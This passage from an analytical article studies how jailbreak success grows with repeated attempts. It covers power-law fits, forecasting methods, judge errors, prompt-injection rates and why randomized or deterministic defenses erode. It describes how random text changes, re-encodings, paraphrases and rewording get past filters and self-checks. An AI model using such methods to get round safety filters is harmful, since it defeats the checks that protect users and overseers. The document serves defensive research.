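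Within 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. These were leading models in late 2024. When the team sent each plain request once, Claude complied with one of the 159 (0.6%) and Gemini with none.

Much of the protection was lost early. Within 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude, more than half of its final total. A run of up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Against the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts. The same approach succeeded on 56% of requests to versions of GPT-4o with altered images and about 71% with altered speech, within 7,200 attempts.

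Random changes worked much better than resending the plain request. After 500 attempts, they had succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, depending on the model. This was up to 22 times the success rate of resending the plain request. At temperature 0, resending it 500 times gained almost nothing.

Varying a request can beat resending it unchanged, even if variation doesn't raise the average chance of success. Suppose half of the possible variations of a request work 20% of the time and the other half never work. Ten fresh variations succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An attacker who picks one variation and sends it ten times has only a 45% chance, because half the time the chosen variation is one that never works. Biroli (2026) proves in *Escaping Alignment* that, in general, fresh variations do at least as well on average as the same number of repeats of one variation.

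The example also helps explain why successful prompts in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues worked again about 20% of the time. Any variation that has succeeded must be one of those that work 20% of the time, so it has a 20% chance of working again, twice the average across all variations.

### Why the average rises slowly

If every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same chance of success on each attempt, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a 0.53% chance per attempt. The success rate would then be 99.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78% after 10,000.

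Hughes and colleagues found that a different formula fits the measured curves well:

−ln(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b).

This is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always changes the left side by the same factor. With b at about 0.28, estimated from the two Claude figures, the formula gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

The chance that any one request is still unbroken after N attempts, meaning that no attempt has succeeded, is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The slower power-law decline appears only in the average over requests with different values of p. The table shows the chance that each of four requests is still unbroken.

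| Attempts (N) | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 32% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% | 9% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.001% |

Protection on each request collapses within about one row of the table, but the number of attempts this takes varies between requests. Average protection therefore falls more gradually, by about 25 percentage points per row from 10 to 10,000 attempts. The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the shape of the curve at large N depends on how many very hard requests there are. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^α, the unbroken share falls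 as a power law, roughly in proportion to N^(−α).

### A forecast from a hundred attempts

Testing a model 10,000 times on every request takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict ASR@N from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a prediction, called SABER, by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution.

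The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β. Here α is the same exponent as in x^α above, but neither parameter is related to the α and β in the earlier sections on smoothing. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and the average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many of the values lie close to zero.

The derivation is short:

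1. For a request with a given p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. The average over all requests weights this by the density of p. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result has the same form as the original distribution with β + N in place of β.
3. The average is therefore a ratio of two known constants: Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, so that Γ(5) = 4! = 24.
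4. When N is large, the second fraction is close to N^(−α).

The unbroken share is therefore a power law, and

ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 30% of requests have p below 1% and 12% have p below 0.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 10.14/6 = 1.69. After 1,000 attempts, N^(−α) is 0.063, so the unbroken share is 1.69 × 0.063 = 10.7% and the success rate is 89.3%.

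| Attempts (N) | Exact ASR@N | Power-law formula | If every request had p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | not valid | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% | 61% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | practically 100% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Breaking 95% takes about 6,600 attempts, and breaking 99% takes about 370,000. A smaller α makes this late stage slower, because Feng and colleagues' formula for the required number of attempts contains the exponent 1/α, which grows as α shrinks. They say the opposite in one passage, which contradicts this formula.

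To make a forecast, they attempt each request 100 times, estimate α from the number of successes per request, and extend the curve from the measured rate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) · (100/N)^α.

Tests on HarmBench covered three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions of the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000), made from 100 attempts, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract and results table give 1.66.) A simpler method, which uses each request's measured success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points.

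The simpler method fails because it sets p = 0 for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 77% and SABER predicted 89%, while the actual rate was 93%.

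The best attack for a single attempt may not be the best for many. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attack suffixes, beat random text changes on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. A large early lead can also shrink. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without a defense, disguising requests as code succeeded on 50% of individual attempts and random text changes on 11%. After 100 attempts, the code disguise had succeeded on 95% of the requests and random changes on 89%.

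A defender who measures only ASR@1 may therefore prepare for the wrong attack. α and β depend on the attack, the judge and the list of requests as well as the model, so they need to be estimated again when any of these changes.

### Does the power law last?

The Beta distribution is convenient, but real values of p needn't follow it. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that the unbroken share can fall much faster than a power law when the attacker adds a strong attack string to the prompt. Their formula for the unbroken share at large N is

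C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

The exponent ν has the same role as α above, and C is a constant. The new parameter μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the hardest request has p = 0.1%, μ is about 0.001. The last factor then reduces the unbroken share to 37% of the power-law value at 1,000 attempts and to 0.005% of it at 10,000.

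The measured curves followed a power law when no attack string was used. Adding one bent the curve for Llama 3.2 3B downward, but the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. A weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, whereas a strong one gives every request a real chance of success.

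Biroli disputes both the power law and the reason for the exponential drop. The main experiments used 400 harmful requests from another collection, AdvBench, and open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The attack varied each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings. For the two largest runs, on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, Biroli drew 100 noise samples per request and generated 300 answers per sample. A separate run on each model then used 10,000 noise samples per request, with one answer per sample.

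RESTA adds this kind of noise as a defense, but in Biroli's tests it weakened refusals. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, doubling the noise raised the share of answers that a judge flagged from 0.1% to 4.5% for the median request. Many of those flags were false, and the noise levels aren't comparable with those in RESTA, which also takes a vote over ten copies. Still, the result shows that noise in the embeddings does not protect a model by itself.

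An attacker who sees only a chatbot's answers can't change its embeddings, so Biroli also tested random changes to the text on one model. The same type of curve fit the results, but with different parameters.

Biroli's model borrows from the physics of glass, where particles sit in traps and need a burst of heat to escape. A harmful answer has to get over a barrier with two parts. One part, A, belongs to the request. The other, H, changes with each sample of noise and matters less at a higher temperature T. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

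p = e^(−A − H/T),

or 1 if that is smaller. In one test with the noise held fixed, a judge flagged 3.1% of answers at temperature 0.5, 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5, so a lower temperature reduced the risk per attempt without removing it.

The logarithm of a request's success probability, averaged over the noise, roughly follows a bell curve across requests. By the judge's labels, the typical request to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on about 1.2% of attempts. A request one standard deviation harder succeeded on 0.2%, and one two standard deviations harder on 0.04%. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken falls at an increasing rate.

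The measurements support this. Biroli estimated the exponent of the power law for that Qwen model at different values of N. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, it rose from 0.33 to 0.89 under one judge and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter one. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by about a quarter at an exponent of 0.13, and by more than three quarters at 0.65.

A forecast that assumes a fixed exponent will therefore tend to overstate the protection left at large N. The earlier studies contain hints of this problem. SABER's forecast of the attacker's success was too low in nine of the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, and too high in two. Hughes and colleagues' power-law forecasts were also consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest attack success rates.

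Biroli's curve fitted the results up to 10,000 attempts better than the Beta distribution did. With the stricter judge on the 7-billion-parameter model, it was typically off by about 7% of the unbroken share, while the Beta curve was off by a factor of about 1.7. The data included 30,000 answers per request (300 for each of 100 noise samples), so this is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about forecasting from little data. For a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, SABER's average error of 1.66 points is small enough for most purposes.

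Biroli attributes the exponential drop to the limited number of test requests. In the table with four requests, for example, the average falls from 9% to 0.001% between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts because the defense fails on the hardest request and the list has no harder one. A fifth request with p = 0.001% would have kept the average higher. Biroli tested this explanation by drawing smaller sets at random from the 400 requests. The drop came later in larger sets, as expected if the hardest request in each set causes it.

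The mathematics is the same in both accounts: any finite list of breakable requests has a smallest p, so the curve must end in an exponential drop. But they give different sources for that smallest p, either the attack or just the length of the list. Biroli's evidence is stronger for random noise, but doesn't cover the crafted attack strings for which Halder and colleagues report the bend. A strong string could raise p for every request and so make the drop start sooner, even if the list's length is what allows the drop to appear. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with lists of different lengths would help distinguish the explanations.

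*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes four families of attacks with yet another curve, an exponential that levels off. But it measures the attacker's effort in computation, and the computation per attempt can vary greatly between attacks, so its curve can't settle the question about N.

### Requests that never gave way

Some requests might have p = 0, so no number of attempts would succeed. A zero-inflated model allows for this by setting p = 0 for a share of requests and drawing p for the rest from a distribution such as the Beta. The success rate then levels off below 100% as attempts increase.

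Biroli's runs included requests that survived all 10,000 attempts. Their number depended heavily on who judged the answers:

| Rule for counting a success | Unbroken, Qwen 2.5 3B (of 400) | Unbroken, Qwen 2.5 7B (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian flags the answer | 0 | 4 |
| HarmBench classifier flags it | 5 | 25 |
| Both judges flag it | 39 | 43 |

If 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.03%, not that it is zero. At 0.03%, another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Biroli therefore treats these requests as having an unknown barrier too high for the test to measure. The fitted curve includes no separate class of unbreakable requests and still closely matches the share left unbroken, so the data neither require nor rule out such a class.

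The share of requests that the attack breaks also depends on which requests are tested. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the smaller Qwen model never gave a harmful answer to 86 of them in 1,950 attempts, according to the stricter judge. That number rises to 135 if an answer counts as harmful only when both judges agree. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually get a harmful answer to any request, but they say that this needs testing with many more attempts.

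A request with p = 0 and one with p = 0.001% are about equally safe against a person typing by hand, but an attacker who can make a million attempts would almost certainly break the second.

### Judge errors over many attempts

A judge's false flags add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. To keep false successes below 10% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 100,000.

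Biroli's two judges, which labeled the same answers from the smaller Qwen model, were far less accurate than that. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the answers and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labeled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting these labels to represent the whole run, Biroli found that only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's flags and 88% when both flagged the same answer.

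These mistakes help explain the exponential drop on the smaller Qwen model. Granite flagged about 1.4% of the answers to the 20 hardest requests as harmful. Biroli checked 97 such flags where the other judge disagreed, and only two were correct. At 1.4% per attempt, a request has a 76% chance of being flagged at least once within 100 attempts. By Granite's labels, even the hardest requests succeeded after a few hundred attempts, but in most cases the model had probably not produced a harmful answer.

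Judges also miss harmful answers. Biroli found three harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed. In total, 3.8 million answers passed both judges. At that rate, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful answers, roughly four times as many as were among the answers that at least one judge flagged. The estimate is rough because it is based on three harmful answers, but even at the low end of its confidence interval, the judges missed more harmful answers than they flagged. The true success rate could therefore be higher than either judge's flags indicate, even though many of those flags were wrong.

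Checking the flags by hand removes false successes but can introduce a different error. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, the search on a request stopped at the first flag that met the stopping rules. If a person later rejected that flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though it had not received all its attempts. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N, which the team says wrongly suggests a limit to the attack. Resuming the search after each rejected flag would fix this.

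The choice of judge can change a result more than the choice of defense. Zhang and colleagues found that two judges differed by up to 40 percentage points on the same answers to requests disguised as code. One judge, a classifier built to screen conversations, reacted to harmful intent in the request even when the answer contained nothing harmful.

### Multi-attempt figures for 2026 models

When developers report figures for several attempts, they now mostly do so for prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as reading email or editing code). The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent follows it. N can be the number of targets as well as tries, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

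In a September 2026 report, Anthropic gave results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, based on attacks that people had devised in public competitions:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

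The last column applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N to the rate for one attempt. The measured rates stay fairly close to the formula's results for these few attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the other developers' models, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the rest failed 24% to 53% of the time. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

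The attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance. A harsher test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which scan for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. The table shows the results for models that reason before they answer.

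| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken (of 40) | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 with probes | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes reduced the number of successful attempts by 78% but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%. Opus 5 with probes stopped 99.6% of attempts but still failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, partly because real attackers rarely know the exact setup they are attacking.

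Repeated attempts can greatly increase the success rate of attacks on earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rate for a hundred attempts would have been 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that an attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

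These tests use different scenarios and attacks, so the percentages don't form a single trend. Comparing developers is even harder. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injections rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score.

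## Does the defense's own randomness help the attacker?

Drawing new noise for each query helps an attacker who resends the same prompt and needs only one attempt to succeed. A defense that reuses its noise prevents this, but its protection still weakens against an attacker who keeps changing the prompt. It also loses the main advantage of randomness, which is making attacks harder to optimize.

### Where image classifiers get their protection

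Lucas and colleagues base their "nag factor" argument on a comparison between fresh and fixed noise. On a single try, a classifier with fresh noise is right as often, on average, as one that reuses the same noise for every image, but its mistakes are spread differently. Suppose fresh noise causes a mistake 10% of the time on each of 100 images. With fixed noise, the classifier gets the same 10 or so images wrong every time. An attacker who submits every image ten times fools the fixed-noise version on only those images, but fools the fresh-noise version at least once on about 65.

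A different attacker has full access to the classifier and adjusts the image step by step. Researchers had often credited randomness with stopping this kind of attack. To test this, Lucas and colleagues made fixed-noise versions of three published defenses and attacked them in the same way as the originals, using a standard set of small photographs.

Once each vote used about five noisy copies, randomized smoothing was equally robust whether the noise was new each time or reused. Its protection therefore came from combining several copies. The second defense, which adds noise to an image and then nudges it toward images that are more typical according to the model, also performed almost identically in both versions.

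The third defense, DiffPure, is a partial exception. It adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. It labeled 88% of the attacked images correctly with fresh noise, but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns brought this back to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. So DiffPure needs only a little variety in its noise. A defense that cycles through three patterns can return at most three different labels for any one image, however many times an attacker submits it.

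### A language model that checks itself

Zhang and colleagues studied how randomness affects defenses for language models. One defense, SAGE, adds an instruction to each request that tells the model to judge whether the request is harmful before answering it. The model writes the judgment and the answer in a single response, so both depend on the same random sampling. The attacker re-encoded each of 100 requests and sent the same re-encoded version 100 times.

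In the comparison described earlier, on Gemma 2 9B, this self-check was the defense that stopped 99.8% of attempts, while the classifier stopped 95.6%. The underlying counts explain why the self-check still lost at least as many requests:

| Defense | Successful attempts (of 10,000) | Requests lost (of 100) | Successes per lost request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check (SAGE) | 23 | 12 | about 2 |
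| Classifier | 444 | 10 | about 44 |

The classifier gives an unchanged prompt nearly the same verdict every time, so its failures are concentrated on the same few requests. The self-check makes a new judgment each time, so its rare failures are scattered over many requests. Zhang and colleagues say a gap of two requests is too small to rank the defenses. But the attack succeeded an average of about two times on each request the self-check lost, so a longer attack would probably defeat it on more requests.

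The two percentages also count attempts that the model itself declined. The classifier blocked only 92.5% of attempts, and the self-check has no blocking step.

To measure how much sampling the judgment weakens the self-check, the team repeated the test at temperature 0. They compared the self-check with SelfDefend, in which a separate model judges the request at temperature 0 regardless of the main model's setting. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each defense failed on, first with sampling and then without.

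| Model | No defense | Self-check (SAGE) | Separate fixed verdict (SelfDefend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Temperature 0 fixes the model's answers as well as its judgments, so even the undefended models lost fewer requests. The team therefore subtracted the undefended model's percentage drop in losses from the drop for each defense. On Gemma, losses fell by 100% with the self-check and by 24% with no defense, a difference of 76 percentage points. Across the four models, this difference ranged from 29 to 82 points for the self-check and from −5 to 25 points for the separate verdict.

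SelfDefend's change is small partly because of the test's design, since the main model's temperature can't affect SelfDefend's verdict. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were measuring the size of the effect, which the design couldn't predict. The self-check's extra drop was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the undefended model's whole drop. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the two defenses could be due to chance. Changing the temperature may also affect how willing a model is to comply, and the comparison with an undefended model only partly corrects for this.

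A sampled verdict isn't always worse than a fixed one. On Gemma and Qwen, the self-check lost fewer requests than SelfDefend even with sampling. Without sampling it lost almost none, so these models judged the requests well and sampling removed part of the benefit. Llama 3.1 8B, however, often wrote out the requested analysis and then failed to act on it, refusing in only 33% of its responses, compared with 97% for Gemma and Qwen.

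The team also tested LLM Self Defense, in which the model reviews its finished answer in a second step. Its extra drop was 8 to 38 points on the three smaller models, less than the self-check's on each. So the main problem seems to be that the self-check combines judging and answering in one response, rather than that a model judges itself. The team recommends a separate, deterministic screening step but didn't measure how much delay and computation it would add or how many harmless requests it would block.

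These counts include some mild failures. In an earlier round with the same self-check, 67, 22 and 15 requests succeeded on the three smaller models, but only 24, 8 and 1 produced details that someone could act on.

### When a defense only makes each attempt less reliable

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes SemanticSmooth, which disrupts attacks while keeping prompts readable. It makes several copies of a prompt and uses a language model to transform each one, for example by correcting its spelling, summarizing it or translating it. It then takes a majority vote on the answers, as SmoothLLM does. A small trained network chooses the transformations, and usually picks summaries for attack prompts and lighter edits, such as spelling corrections, for ordinary ones.

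On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34%, even though the attack targeted the defended system. The model's score for ordinary answers fell only slightly, from 86.9% to 84.4%. But these tests recorded one result for each of 50 requests, so they don't measure how quickly the protection fades with more attempts.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with a version that paraphrases each prompt five times and takes a vote. The attacker again sent a fixed re-encoding of each request:

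| Model | Success per attempt, without → with defense | ASR@100, without → with defense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% → 33% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% → 33% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% → 3% | 97% → 54% |

On Llama and Qwen, the defense lowered the success rate per attempt by a third but ASR@100 by only two to four points. A request that takes two attempts on average without the defense takes three with it, which makes little difference to an attacker who can make 100. On Gemma, the defense stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This protected many requests, but attacks on more than half still succeeded within 100 attempts.

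The protection may be weaker in practice than these figures suggest, because the defense's judge was given the original request. A real service facing a re-encoded prompt wouldn't have that request.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that some defenses that rewrite prompts can't make every output safe, and that randomness doesn't help. They score each prompt by how unsafe the model's output is, and call the prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They assume the score changes smoothly between nearby prompts. The average score after a random rewrite must also change smoothly, and for safe prompts it must equal the original score.

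The proof uses the difference between a prompt's average score after rewriting and its original score. This difference is zero for every safe prompt. Because it changes smoothly, it must also be zero at the edge of the safe region, where the original score is exactly τ. The rewrites of a prompt there therefore have an average score of τ, so either they all score exactly τ or some score higher. If some score higher, an attacker who keeps resending the prompt will eventually get one of them.

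The theorem doesn't rule out a working defense. An output that scores slightly above τ may be harmless if τ is low enough. A filter that abruptly switches from accepting to blocking breaks the smoothness assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The prompt at the edge is also a point in a continuous space of prompts, and may not correspond to any actual text.

### Why a deterministic filter also erodes

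A deterministic filter that blocks a prompt will block it every time it is resent, but a changed version may get through. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of using 100 attempts on each request to Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts screened by the classifier Llama Guard 3. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once.

| What the attacker sends | No defense | Self-check (SAGE) | Filter |
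|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random text changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| A fixed re-encoding | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A re-encoding of varied wordings | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Varying the wording before re-encoding it defeats the filter, raising the number of successful requests from 13 to 57. Against the self-check, the same change raised the number only from 67 to 74, which could be chance. Re-encoding defeats the self-check even without varied wording, given enough repetition. Each defense is strong against the attack that beats the other, so the team suggests using both, but they did not test whether the combination would stop varied re-encodings.

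Random text changes got more requests past the filter than the fixed re-encoding did (53 compared with 14), even though a smaller share of attempts passed (2.6% compared with 13.2%). With the re-encoding, 10 requests passed all 100 times, 4 passed some of the time and 86 never passed.

The model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. Of the 53 requests that random changes got through, only 16 led to a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 14 re-encoded ones. Most of the 53 reached the model as ordinary harmful requests, which it often refuses.

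Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's strength against a filter depends on the number of independent probes, meaning attempts that require a new decision from the filter. A hundred copies of one prompt count as a single probe, and a hundred different prompts can count as many only if they differ in ways that affect the filter. The team tested this with paraphrases and random text changes, using about 100 different prompts per request for each method. Llama Guard let through paraphrases of 86 requests and random changes of 53. Another filter, WildGuard, let through paraphrases of 67 and random changes of 93. A defender who tests a filter with only one kind of variation could therefore pick the kind that gets fewer requests through.

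One possible remedy is to convert all the variants of a prompt to one standard form before screening it. The team tried this with a normalization step that standardizes unusual characters, converts capitals to lowercase and merges extra spaces, but each request still had 100 different forms afterward. The step undoes random capitalization but does not unscramble words, and the scrambling alone kept every variant distinct.

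On Llama 3.1 8B, normalization raised the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 11.3% to 15.0%, which the team attributes to the model receiving cleaner text. The effect disappeared by 100 attempts.

Reducing the attacker to one probe wouldn't have stopped the erosion completely. With WildGuard and the normalization step, the fixed re-encoding kept 53% of its undefended success rate at one attempt and 61% at 100, although the team had predicted that a filter's protection against it would stay constant over repeated attempts. The filter's verdict on the re-encoded prompt was fixed, but the model behind it generated a new answer each time. For random text changes, the share rose more, from 56% to 88%.

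### The case for randomness

The best evidence for randomness comes from attacks that search for a working prompt. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that has full access to the model and the defense, and optimizes its suffix against both together. Under this attack, three models refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests when protected by any of four deterministic defenses, but still refused 62% to 88% when protected by any of three randomized ones.

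Chen and colleagues think that noise hides working suffixes from the search but doesn't remove them. They point out that a 20-token suffix is long enough to change the meaning of a request, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A safety detector should then label the prompt safe, so they expect true robustness to be low.

That example doesn't show that a successful attack existed, because a suffix that really makes a request harmless gives the attacker nothing.

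Their tests of the attack itself are more convincing. A shortened version of the attack succeeded 88% of the time against a deterministic filter on Llama 3 8B. When the search split the text into tokens slightly differently from the defended system, success fell to 9%. Such a small mismatch can make a defense look strong, so noise that disturbs every step of the search could do the same.

Deterministic defenses are easier to check for this kind of false strength than defenses that add fresh noise, which can give different results for the same input on different tries. Lucas and colleagues propose searching small slices of the space around an image exhaustively and comparing the results with those of a standard attack. On one deterministic defense, a single run of the attack found only 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the exhaustive search found 95%. The defense had mostly made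 the vulnerable images harder to find.

Still, noise makes some attacks fail, which helps a defender whose opponents have limited time and skill. It also slows an attacker who has to learn from refusals and answers alone, as the earlier calculation showed, but it gives no protection against ready-made prompts that need only luck to succeed.

### Can a defense reuse its noise?

A defender could use the same noise for every query. This stops resampling but loses the certificate, which requires noise that is independent of the attacker's input. If the attacker knows the fixed noise, the input only has to work against those particular noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their smoothing experiment, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage once votes used at least five copies.

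Keeping the fixed noise secret may not be enough if the attacker can learn about it from the answers. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) give a rough idea of this danger with a result from statistics in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*. They study a system that holds a hidden sample of data and adds fresh noise to every answer. The attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Each question assigns random values to the candidates for one hidden element, and the attacker keeps a running score of how well each candidate fits the noisy answers until, after many questions, the right candidate stands out.

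In the paper's hardest case, no amount of noise keeps the system accurate for more questions than roughly the number of elements in the sample. Like the sample, a fixed noise pattern is a hidden quantity that affects every answer, though the result itself isn't about random seeds or language models.

Privacy systems have tried a better arrangement, which reuses the same noise when a question is repeated and draws new noise for a new question. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes one such system for collecting answers from many users. Suppose each user's software reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Either report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so ε = ln 3. If the software drew new noise for every report, anyone could recover the true answer by taking the majority of a hundred reports.

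*RAPPOR* avoids this by drawing the noisy answer once, storing it and using it in place of the truth from then on. It also adds fresh noise to each report so that an observer can't easily use the stored answer to track the user. Averaging the reports removes only this fresh noise and recovers the stored answer, which may be false. The guarantee of ln 3 therefore holds for any number of reports.

Reusing a stored noisy answer protects fully only if the true answer never changes or its changes are uncorrelated. When the true answer changes, the software has to draw and store a new noisy one, and a series of related answers can reveal more than any single one. An attacker who keeps editing a jailbreak prompt is in a similar position, because each edit is a new input with its own noise.

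Diffix, a commercial system for asking statistical questions about a private database, shows how an attacker can exploit this. It allows unlimited questions and protects people by adding "sticky" noise to the answers. The software computes the noise from a secret value and the text of each condition in a question, such as an age or a postal code. Part of the noise also depends on which people meet all the conditions. Repeating a question returns the same noisy answer, so an attacker learns nothing by averaging the repeats.

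Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, defeated this design in three steps. They compared pairs of questions so that part of the noise canceled out. They used the remaining noise, which depended on who matched the conditions, to infer something about those people. Finally, they asked the same question in logically equivalent forms, each of which received different noise.

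On four real datasets, the attack inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of people, with 93% to 97% accuracy and a median of 304 questions per person. An optimized version targeted 55% of people and was right 92% of the time, using at most 32 questions per person.

A jailbreak defense could copy the idea by computing its random seed from a secret key and the exact text of the prompt. Resending the prompt would then always give the same verdict, and an attacker without the key couldn't predict the noise for a new prompt. But a request in natural language can be reworded in even more ways than a database query. To keep an attacker from getting new noise by rewording, the defense would have to give every wording of the same request the same noise, and simple text cleaning fell far short of that in the normalization experiment.

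Reused noise also makes mistakes permanent. If a single noisy pass lets through 10% of prompts, those prompts work every time, and an attacker who finds one can share it. With fresh noise, the same prompt would fail nine times out of ten for the next person. The difference matters little to an attacker who wants one piece of information, but a lot to one who wants to use the same prompt against thousands of AI agents.

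### Screening each prompt many times

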